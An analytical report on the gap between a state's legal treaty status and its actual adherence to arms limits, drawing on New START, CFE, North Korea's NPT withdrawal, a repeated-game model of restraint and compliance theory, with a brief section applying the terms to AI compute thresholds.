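# Leaving an agreement but keeping its limits: declared and actual adherence in arms control and AI governance

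## Treaty status and actual conduct: the basic terms

An arms control agreement is an undertaking between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. A state's legal status is whether the agreement currently binds it, and its conduct is whether its forces stay within the agreed limits. Anyone judging a case has to establish these two facts separately. People often infer conduct from legal status, assuming that a state will start building weapons if it leaves a treaty and is complying if it stays in, but both inferences have failed often enough to be unreliable.

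### What an agreement contains

A treaty's central limits are its numerical ceilings, which get most of the attention. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that was in force from February 2011 to February 2026, had three. The U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the treaty lists them as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. Central limits need not apply from the first day. Each side had seven years to meet those in New START, so until February 2018 a party could have more than 1,550 deployed warheads and still be in full compliance. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

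A ceiling means little without counting rules, which define which items count toward it and how many each counts as. The START treaty that expired in 2009 assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and treated launchers as almost always loaded. Its successor, New START, counted the warheads actually on each missile, and counted a launcher as deployed only if it had a missile inside. It did not count warheads in storage. The negotiators chose a much cruder rule for bombers. Because neither country kept loaded bombers on alert any more, each nuclear-equipped bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. One estimate for 2009 put 856 warheads with Russia's 77 heavy bombers, which would have counted as 77 warheads under New START.

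So "within the limits" always means within the limits under a particular set of counting rules. While a treaty is in force, both sides use the same rules. After it lapses, a government that promises to stay under 1,550 may or may not mean 1,550 as counted under the old rules, and an outside analyst may be counting something else.

The rest of the machinery exists so that each side can check the other:

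- Data exchange. Under New START each side gave the other a complete database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and related facilities, and updated it every six months.
- Notifications. Between updates, each side reported changes as they happened: weapons moved, converted or destroyed, missiles launched, new types introduced.
- Inspections. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to a wider range of declared or formerly declared sites. At a missile base, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, the inspectors picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could drape covers over the warheads to protect their design, but the number had to be plain to see.

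Each side also had its national technical means, the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state uses to watch another without entering its territory. These work without the other side's help, while data exchange, notifications and inspections stop when the other side stops cooperating. Disputes went to a joint commission that met at least twice a year unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

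A state can perform some of these duties and not others. It might keep its warheads under the ceiling but refuse every inspection, or allow inspections but hold too many warheads. The statement "They are still observing the treaty" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which duties they are performing.

### Forms of legal status

Most of the vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A protocol, a convention or an exchange of notes can be a treaty if the parties meant to create legal duties.

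According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing a treaty that requires ratification confirms the text and shows willingness to continue the treaty-making process, but does not establish consent to be bound. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is much looser than the treaty itself, so a signatory whose forces already exceed a ceiling the treaty would impose is arguably doing nothing wrong.

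Ratification is the act by which a state tells the other parties that it consents to be bound. Journalists also use the word for a domestic vote to approve a treaty, which causes confusion. The US Senate approved New START in December 2010, but the treaty did not enter into force until 5 February 2011, when the American and Russian foreign ministers exchanged their instruments of ratification in Munich. The two states then became parties, obliged to perform the treaty in good faith. Ratification by only some states may not be enough to bring a treaty into force. An adapted version of the CFE treaty, signed in 1999, never entered into force because the NATO members declined to ratify it.

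Suspension means that a party stops performing some or all of its treaty duties without ending the treaty. Under the United Nations convention, this is lawful if the treaty allows it, if all the parties consent, or on a few other grounds. The main one here is a material breach by another party, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A valid suspension releases the parties concerned from performing the treaty towards each other, but they must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. Announcing a suspension does not make it valid. If the other side rejects the grounds, one government will say its duties are suspended, and the other will accuse it of violating them. Such a dispute can last for years. Russia suspended the CFE treaty in 2007 and withdrew only in 2023.

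Withdrawal ends a party's membership in a treaty. Arms control treaties usually require a period of notice, and the party's duties continue until it ends. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Once withdrawal takes effect, the state has no further duty to perform the treaty, but any duties under other international law remain.

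A treaty can also expire, which ends it for all parties without any of them withdrawing. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The parties extended it by the full five years in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

Some agreements are political commitments that governments intend to keep, or at least intend others to believe in, while avoiding legal duties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was one, and the United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as another. A recent example is from the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, where the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable. Vladimir Putin said that the text would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

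An agreement's title does not determine whether it is binding. According to the United Nations guide, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that a text is not binding, but the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty. A state can also make a promise alone, for example by declaring a moratorium, which is a revocable promise not to do something, often conditional on another state's restraint. Moratoria are normally political rather than legal commitments, but a declaration by one state can create a legal duty if the state intends it to. The guide's example is Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal.

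### Four combinations of status and conduct

If status is reduced to bound or not bound, and conduct to keeping the limits or exceeding them, four combinations result:

- Bound and keeping: by February 2018, when New START's central limits took effect, the United States and Russia had both brought their forces within them.
- Bound and exceeding: in June 1998 the US government reported violations of the CFE treaty by five of its parties, and holdings above the treaty's ceilings were among them.
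- Not bound and keeping: the United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear forces, and stayed within its limits for years all the same.
- Not bound and exceeding: after the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, Japan built battleships far heavier than the treaty had allowed.

This report is mainly about keeping an agreement's limits without being bound by them. This is usually called de facto observance, and the term covers both a state that has no legal duty and a state that denies having one. The second case is included because of disputes over suspension. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the numerical limits, while the United States continued to accuse it of violating the treaty. Whether Russia was still bound depends on whose legal argument one accepts.

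The opposite case is a party that remains in a treaty but exceeds its limits. Its legal status reassures people, even though it is not complying.

The scheme does not capture every violation, because "exceeding" refers only to the limits, and a party can violate a treaty while staying within them. The 1998 report on the CFE treaty listed Russia and Ukraine among the violators, although both were within their limits. The report also cited the denial of full access to inspectors.

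### Why the difference matters

Suppose a state has withdrawn from a treaty that limited it to 1,000 deployed warheads. It has 950 deployed, several thousand in storage, and room on its missiles for 800 more. It says it will stay under 1,000.

A military planner in the rival state cares about the 950 deployed warheads, but more about the 800 in storage. The headroom, the distance between the number deployed and the limit, is 50 warheads. The larger danger is upload, which means placing stored warheads on deployed missiles that have room for more. Upload could raise the total to 1,750, which would be a breakout, or rapid move well above the limit. The planner wants to know how long that would take and how much warning there would be. Treaty membership matters to that calculation mainly because it used to provide inspections and data.

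A count of 950 warheads under a limit of 1,000 does not by itself show what a state legally owes, or to whom. If the state is still a party to the treaty, a 1,001st warhead may be a material breach, which would entitle the other side to suspend or end the treaty. If the state's withdrawal has taken effect and its promise to keep to the limit is only political, the same warhead would break that promise but not the treaty. Other governments could protest or build more warheads themselves, but they could not allege a treaty violation.

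The negotiator wants to know why the state is showing restraint. It may want to keep a new treaty possible, lack the money for more warheads, or be waiting to see what its rival does. These motives lead to quite different offers in negotiations, but the count of 950 is consistent with all of them.

The three can look at the same evidence and reach answers that sound contradictory ("the threat has grown", "there is no violation", "they want to talk") without any of them being mistaken. Much confusion in public argument about such cases comes from using evidence that bears on one person's question to answer another's.

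### Terms for agreements on AI

Most proposals for limits on artificial intelligence start from computing power, which would be counted in place of warheads. An AI chip is a processor built to perform very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, and these operations make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands of them, with the power supply, cooling and network connections that let them work as one machine.

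Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. Multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds gives an estimate of training compute. For example, ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), complete roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

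A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or training is forbidden. The run just described would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and fall below one of 10²⁶. A threshold serves the same purpose as a central limit in an arms control treaty, and it needs counting rules just as much. These rules would determine, for instance, whether further training of a finished model adds to its total, or whether two runs that contribute to one model count as one.

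The Vienna rules cover treaties between states. The US government's test for an international agreement, in the federal regulations (eCFR), requires that the parties intend to be legally bound and that each be a state, a state agency or an intergovernmental organization. A private company is none of these. When an AI developer promises to test its models or to stop training at some level of danger, it makes a voluntary commitment, which it can normally rewrite on its own unless a contract or a domestic law holds it to the original.

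A treaty on AI would bind governments, but where private companies do the training, whether the limits were kept would depend on the companies' conduct. A government that agreed to a compute threshold would answer for data centres it might not own or run, whereas the missiles counted under New START belonged to the two states that signed it.

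## Establishing what a party has left and what it still promises

Before counting any missiles, an assessor needs to know which duties a state still has and what it has promised beyond them. Most of the evidence for both is in the treaty text, the notices governments have sent each other, and the public statements of their officials.

The Vienna Convention supplies most of the legal rules. Russia is a party to it, but the United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, according to Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023). The rules therefore apply between the two countries only where they are also customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding. In 1997 the International Court of Justice treated the rules on ending and suspending treaties as custom in many respects. The Convention's procedural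 steps, such as waiting periods, are less clearly custom.

### The rules at each stage of membership

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how little governments rely on this duty. The treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions, but it has never entered into force. The United States never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Both remain signatories, and a test explosion would clearly defeat the treaty's purpose. Yet their presidents treated testing as a matter of reciprocity. In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Vladimir Putin answered that Russia would reciprocate if anyone tested, as CBS News reported in *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear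 weapons* (2026).

A party can revoke its notice of withdrawal under Article 68 at any time before the notice takes effect. A party that broke the treaty while it was a member remains responsible for the breach after it leaves.

Articles 57 to 62 contain the grounds for suspension. Apart from the treaty's own terms, the consent of the parties and a later treaty on the same subject, a state can rely on three:

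- Material breach (Article 60). In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to end the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with many parties, the rest must usually act together, although a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Impossibility (Article 61). This requires that something indispensable for performing the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, so it rarely matters in arms control.
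- Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62). The drafters worded this one as a prohibition with exceptions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they have yet to perform. A state cannot use this ground if it caused the change by breaking an international obligation to another party.

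Article 65 also requires the state to notify the other parties of its grounds and, except in cases of special urgency, to wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties have to look for a peaceful settlement.

Article 72 requires states not to obstruct the resumption of a suspended treaty, which gives even a state that has validly suspended one some legal reason to stay near the treaty's limits. If the state deployed hundreds of warheads above the ceiling during the suspension, it would have to remove them before the treaty could operate again, and the other side could fairly call the deployment obstruction.

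### Russia's suspension of New START

New START has a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. Each side could make that judgement for itself, so Russia could easily have withdrawn lawfully but chose not to.

The New START dispute began over inspections, which both sides had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. In November, it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission and refused to set a new date. The State Department reported both refusals as breaches in January 2023. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), written for the American Society of International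 Law, describes these events.

Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, stressing that Russia was not withdrawing. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave two legal grounds in a statement that day. It accused the United States of a material breach, chiefly for removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by renaming them or declaring them converted, without letting Russia properly verify the conversions. It also alleged a fundamental change of circumstances, arguing that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and had thereby abandoned the mutual trust and indivisible security on which the treaty's preamble rests. The ministry also complained about American missile defences, obstacles to Russian inspectors, and Ukrainian attacks, allegedly with American help, on bases covered by the treaty.

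The United States replied in a diplomatic note of 14 March that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia remained bound. The annual US *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* continued to treat each missed inspection, notification and data update as a new violation.

One American argument against Russia's suspension of New START was that the treaty does not provide for suspension. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie 2024) quotes two of the treaty's negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, making this argument. They are right about the text, but that does not make suspension illegal, because Articles 60 and 62 of the Vienna Convention apply whether or not a treaty mentions suspension. A Hoover Institution paper makes this point against analysts who called the very idea illegal. The United States also suspended its own participation in the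 CFE treaty in late 2023, after Russia had left, although that treaty has no suspension clause either. The dispute therefore depends on whether Russia had good grounds for suspending New START.

Russia's most serious complaint was about converted American launchers. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers against a limit of 800, so if Russia was right about even one of the hundred it said were uncounted, the United States was over the limit. The State Department denied the charge. Russia had been making this complaint in public since 2018 but still agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty by five years. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state loses the right to rely on a breach if, knowing the facts, it agrees that the treaty stays in force. Russia could answer that the breach was continuing, or that extending a treaty is not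 the same as waiving a complaint. But on 8 February 2023, less than two weeks before the suspension, it was still declaring its "unwavering commitment" to New START.

The argument from changed circumstances is weaker. In the 1997 case, Hungary claimed that the political upheavals of 1989 released it from a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams, but the court found that the political conditions of the time had not been an essential basis of the deal. Russia can rightly say that an arms treaty is much more closely tied to politics than a dam treaty is, but its duties had hardly changed. The limit was 1,550 warheads both before and after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia's promise to keep observing it is hard to reconcile with a claim that events had transformed the obligation. The argument probably fails in any case because a state cannot rely on its own wrongdoing, and the invasion,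 which the UN General Assembly condemned in March 2022 as a violation of the UN Charter, produced most of the circumstances Russia complained of.

Russia had a reasonable point about inspections. *Whither New START*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports Russia's claim that inspectors could gather intelligence useful for attacks on the bases they visited. No government would find that easy to accept in wartime. But the worry would support closing particular bases for a time, which the United States said was the purpose of the exemption clause. It does not explain why Russia also stopped sending data and refused to meet.

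Russia did not wait three months either. It notified the United States on 28 February and stopped its notifications the same day.

The American position is clearly the stronger one, but "legally invalid" was the judgment of one party to the dispute, and no court ruled on it. Being right also gave Washington no means of getting inspectors back into Russia. The United States had likewise never recognized Russia's 2007 suspension of the CFE treaty, and Chatham House observes that this made no material difference to what Russia did.

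### Countermeasures

From March 2023 the United States also stopped performing parts of New START, but it called its steps countermeasures rather than a suspension. A valid suspension removes a duty while it lasts, whereas a countermeasure leaves the duty in place and the other state's earlier breach legally excuses the failure to perform. Under the law of state responsibility, a countermeasure must aim to bring the other side back into compliance, be proportionate to the injury and be reversible as far as possible. It must end once the other side complies.

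The State Department claimed to meet these conditions in US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), and said that it had notified Russia in advance and would reverse every step if Russia returned to compliance. By June 2023 the two countries were doing nearly the same things:

| Duty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Central limits | Promised to keep them, as a voluntary step | Said it was keeping them, as a treaty duty |
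| Twice-yearly data | Stopped | Withheld from 30 March, with a few totals published in May |
| Notifications of changes | Stopped on 28 February | Withheld from 1 June |
| Inspections | Refused since August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas and flight clearances |
| Telemetry (flight data from missile tests) | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Withheld |
| Notice of missile launches | Continued under a 1988 agreement | Continued under the same agreement |

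An observer who saw only this conduct could not tell which country considered itself bound by the treaty. The United States held that it would have to resume inspections if Russia did, and that either side would violate the treaty by exceeding 1,550 warheads. Russia held that the limits had become a matter of policy rather than legal obligation.

Telemetry was an odd item on the American list, because the United States did not owe this data and so needed no legal justification for withholding it. The department itself noted that the treaty required an exchange only for an agreed number of launches, and the two sides had agreed on none.

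### Reading a promise of restraint

Having settled the legal status as far as possible, the assessor turns to what the state has promised. Officials often word such promises loosely and reporters shorten them further, so it pays to find the original text. Seven questions cover most cases, the first two about status and the rest about the promise:

1. Did the state ever become a party, and did the treaty enter into force?
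2. What has the state done to change its position, on what ground and from what date, and who disputes it?
3. Who made the promise, and who has the power to change it?
4. Which duties does it cover, and under whose counting rules?
5. What conditions does it carry, and who decides whether they have been met?
6. When does it end?
7. Can the state revoke it without notice?

Russia's promise of February 2023 answers these questions fairly well. The Foreign Ministry said in writing that Russia would "strictly comply" with the treaty's quantitative restrictions "within the life cycle of the Treaty". The promise covered the three central limits but left out data, notifications of changes and inspections. It had an end date, 5 February 2026, and no stated condition. The ministry also promised to keep announcing missile launches, but the 1988 agreement already required Russia to do that.

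Who spoke matters more for the terms on which Russia would return to the treaty. The ministry asked for "honest efforts" towards general de-escalation. In his speech, Putin asked for much more: an end to American support for Ukraine, and talks that would include France and Britain, according to Bugos's *Russia Suspends New START* (2023). Putin's terms carry more weight because the suspension law left the decision to resume to him, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia’s participation in New START treaty* (2023) reported.

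The later statements are harder to interpret. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep the ceilings for at least a year after the treaty expired. *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (Höller, 2026) reports that Trump rejected this, while Moscow says it never received a formal reply. Both accounts can be true, since Trump criticized the treaty in public. When the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared that the parties were no longer bound by "any obligations or symmetrical declarations". On 11 February 2026 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that the president's moratorium remained in effect as long as the United States did not exceed the limits.

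The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits* (2026) calls this backtracking. The tone did change, but a state can say both that it has no obligation and that it will hold back for now. The larger change was from the mutual arrangement Putin had offered in September to the moratorium Lavrov described in February, which Russia kept on its own. Reports of an informal six-month deal did not alter that. The Kremlin's spokesman said he found any informal extension hard to imagine, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

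Lavrov's promise is much weaker than the one of 2023. It covers only the numerical limits, has no stated end date, and does not require Russia to give notice before dropping it. If he meant the moratorium on the terms Putin first offered, it runs until at least February 2027, but he did not say so. The promise depends on the United States staying within the limits, and Russia alone judges whether it has. In 2023 Russia said that the United States had more than 100 launchers and bombers outside the count. Taken at face value, that charge meant the Americans were already over the limit, so Lavrov's condition had failed before he stated it. Moscow evidently does not apply the condition that way, which leaves it free to decide later that the United States has crossed the limit.

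A promise like this could in principle bind Russia legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere had created a legal duty, because France had meant to commit itself. But the Russian ministry has described the 2023 pledge as voluntary, and Lavrov's words left Russia a way out, so it is hard to find an intention to be bound in either statement.

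Statements by third parties need the same care. In November 2026 the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, expressed regret that Russia's initiative to preserve the status quo under New START "was not implemented", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). The statement refers to the joint arrangement that Putin proposed and Washington never accepted. It neither renews nor cancels what Lavrov said, so it doesn't show that the moratorium has ended.

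### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave that notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it announced in a joint statement with the United States that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

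The first two questions on the list are already hard to answer for North Korea. It had become a party and the treaty was in force, but the effect of its June announcement was unclear. Article 68 allows a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea had revoked its notice, it was an ordinary party again and would have to give a fresh three months' notice to leave. If it had only paused the notice period, it could leave with one day's notice. North Korea claimed a "special status" in the treaty and limited the inspections it would accept, while the IAEA continued to regard it as fully bound.

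North Korea's government had made the promise jointly with the United States but could decide alone how long it lasted. The promise had no end date and no notice period. It preserved North Korea's membership but did not settle the subject of the dispute, which was what inspections the country would allow.

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was far more specific. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and the plants that served them, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for two reactors of a less dangerous type, with a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea also agreed to remain a party to the NPT. The United States treated the framework as a non-binding political commitment, which added to a treaty duty whose status the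 two sides described differently.

Applying question 4 reveals a gap in the freeze, which covered only named plutonium facilities. Inspectors monitored those facilities, and the freeze held there for eight years. But uranium enrichment can also produce material for a bomb, and it needs no reactor. The framework covered enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to carry out an agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants. Inspectors at the frozen reactors could have correctly reported that North Korea was keeping the freeze while it worked on enrichment elsewhere. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of working on enrichment. The fuel shipments stopped, and in December North Korea restarted its facilities and expelled the inspectors.

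On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, counting the three-month notice period from its 1993 notice. It seems to me more likely that its June 1993 statement had revoked that notice, since the rule provides only for revocation, not suspension. In that case, the earliest possible withdrawal date was 10 April 2003.

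In its January announcement, North Korea also said that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons and that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would serve only peaceful purposes such as electricity. This promise came from the government itself and covered the most important duty in the treaty it was leaving. But "at this stage" gave no end date, North Korea could drop the promise without notice, and nobody remained in the country to check. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

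The other parties to the NPT have never agreed on whether or when North Korea left. After North Korea's nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that the country "retract its announcement of withdrawal", which leaves open whether it had left.

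## Why parties keep limits that no longer bind them

The wording of a promise doesn't reliably predict how long a state will keep it. The United States never ratified SALT II but stayed within its limits for seven years. Its promise to do so depended on Soviet restraint, much as Lavrov's promise depends on American restraint. To predict how long restraint will last, an assessor needs to know its causes, because each stops operating under different conditions.

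### Five causes and the evidence for each

A state may stay within a limit because it is unable to exceed it. Its missile factories may already be working at full capacity, or a war may be using up the money. Budgets, production figures and the age of its existing weapons can help show this, but the clearest evidence is what happens after the shortage ends. If the numbers rise immediately, the limit had little to do with the restraint. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) predicted that the war in Ukraine would divert Russian money from long-range nuclear forces. But lack of money explains restraint on missiles and submarines much better than restraint on warheads, because a state with warheads in storage and room on its missiles can exceed a warhead ceiling cheaply.

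A state may also keep a limit because it has no plans to exceed it. Plans written before the agreement are the best evidence of this, though governments rarely publish them in full. Without them, an assessor can look at what the state did to get under the limit. If it scrapped weapons with years of service left, or cancelled a programme it had already funded, it probably wanted more than the limit allowed. If it retired only weapons that were already due to go, it gave up nothing to meet the limit. This kind of restraint lasts until the state's plans change, and they may change for reasons unrelated to the rival's behaviour.

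A state that fears a matching build-up would like more weapons but expects its rival to build more too, which would raise both sides' costs and give neither an advantage. Such a state can be expected to watch the rival's numbers closely, make its own restraint conditional on them, and keep the means to expand quickly, such as open production lines. It should also be less restrained when the rival is less able to respond. If the rival closes its only warhead plant and the state still holds back, the state probably has some other reason for its restraint.

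States may also keep to old limits to preserve the chance of a later agreement. If so, they are likely to renew their restraint before talks and drop it if the talks collapse. A state with this motive wants others to notice what it is giving up, so it will usually announce its restraint. A state that only fears its rivals would match a build-up has less reason to publicize it.

Some governments object to a treaty's inspections but not to its limits. A refusal to admit inspectors proves little by itself, because a state that was cheating would refuse them too. It helps to know which sites the state closes and whether it offers another way of checking. The clearest case in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential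 palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for concealing weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so Saddam had good reason to fear inspectors even with no weapons to hide. Senior American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

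A state that objects to inspections might leave a treaty or comply with only part of it, but that objection does not explain why it then keeps the limits. At least one of the other causes must also apply. Iraq, for example, planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

### When fear of a matching build-up is enough

Game theorists analyse this fear with a repeated game, in which two players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier moves. Here the players are states, and in every period each either keeps the limit or exceeds it. A state receives R in a period when both keep the limit, P when both have exceeded it, and T when it has exceeded the limit and its rival has not yet matched it. The fear matters only if T > R > P. Each state would then gain by exceeding the limit alone, but both would lose if both exceeded it.

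The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. A government that cares a lot about the future has a d close to 1. The detection delay L is the number of periods in which a state that exceeds the limit receives the payoff T before its rival finds out and responds. After that, both states build up permanently.

A state that always keeps the limit receives R in every period. The total value today is

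R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that exceeds the limit receives T for L periods and P in every period afterwards, which is worth

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d).

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^L(T − P), which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator on the right is the temptation, which is what a state gains per period by exceeding the limit while its rival still keeps to it. The denominator is how far its payoff falls once the rival responds.

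Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, a party does better by keeping the limit if the delay is at most six periods, and by exceeding it if the delay is seven. The total value of keeping the limit is 30, while that of exceeding it is about 28.7 with a six-period delay and 30.9 with a seven-period delay. For a less patient party, with d = 0.7, keeping the limit is better only if the delay is at most one period.

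The condition does not include legal status, so if the payoffs, the discount factor and the delay stay the same, a state has as much reason to hold back the day after a treaty expires as the day before. The end of a treaty can still matter, because inspectors leave and data exchanges stop, which lengthens the delay. In the example, the state would still hold back if the delay rose from two periods to six, but not if it rose to seven.

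The same condition covers some of the other causes. If a state has no use for more weapons, or could obtain them only at ruinous cost, T is no greater than R and restraint holds however long the delay. If the state also hopes for a later agreement, it loses that agreement too by building up. Lowering P from 1 to 0 to represent this loss reduces the right-hand side of the condition to 0.4 and raises the longest tolerable delay from six periods to eight.

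The model leaves out a good deal:

- Detection is a matter of chance. Suppose the rival has the same probability of discovering an excess in each period and responds in the next. With the payoffs above and d = 0.9, a probability of one in nine is enough to sustain restraint. The average wait is then nine periods, longer than the fixed delay of six, because the possibility of early discovery weighs more heavily than the possibility of late discovery.
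- Rivals make mistakes. The model has no false alarms, but a government may respond to an excess that never happened, and both sides then build up for nothing.
- Permanent punishment is hard to believe. If the two sides return to restraint after a time, a one-period delay requires only two periods of matching build-up to remove the gain from cheating. A six-period delay requires 21, and few governments could credibly threaten that.
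- States can exceed a limit by a little. A small excess brings a small gain and may bring no response, so a rule that deters a large build-up may not stop a state from creeping over the line.

The payoffs may also depend on legal status, even though it is not a term in the formula. If breaking a treaty angers allies and voters more than breaking a voluntary promise does, a state caught exceeding the limits loses more while the treaty is in force, so P is lower during that time. Whether P is lower in practice is an empirical question, and the main theories of compliance imply different answers.

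### Theories of compliance

Scholars disagree first about how tempting it usually is to exceed a limit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that the temptation is usually small because states mostly sign agreements that barely change what they do. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states generally comply with treaties even though nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes without asking how hard the pieces were. They argue for measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

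In a model of tariffs that start at 100 percent, with a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of much more than 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. If arms limits work the same way, a shallow limit can survive the loss of its legal force quite easily because it needed little enforcement, while a deep limit needs a strong threat of retaliation with or without a treaty.

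Their weakest point is how they treat exceptions. They accept that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons made deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions. They answer that the cuts may look deeper than they were because they are compared with the arms production of a political system that no longer existed. This explanation fits the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty poorly, since it was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a state makes deep cuts without being forced to, one can say that its intentions had changed and the cuts were shallow after all.

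Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that governments make such calculations often. Working out costs and benefits takes time and staff, so officials usually follow an existing rule unless something important has changed. In a bureaucracy, anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues whose procedures assume compliance. Years of negotiating a treaty also shape what a government thinks its interests are. A limit may therefore match a state's plans because the treaty influenced them, a possibility that Downs and colleagues' measure of depth tends to miss.

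Chayes and Chayes also think the legal obligation itself encourages compliance. Their hypothetical example is the Soviet Union building a nationwide missile defence. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted such defences, the United States would have made a suitable military or political response. With the treaty in force, building the defence would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship and endangered cooperation for years. In the repeated game, P is therefore lower when the limit is legally binding, so restraint can survive a longer detection delay.

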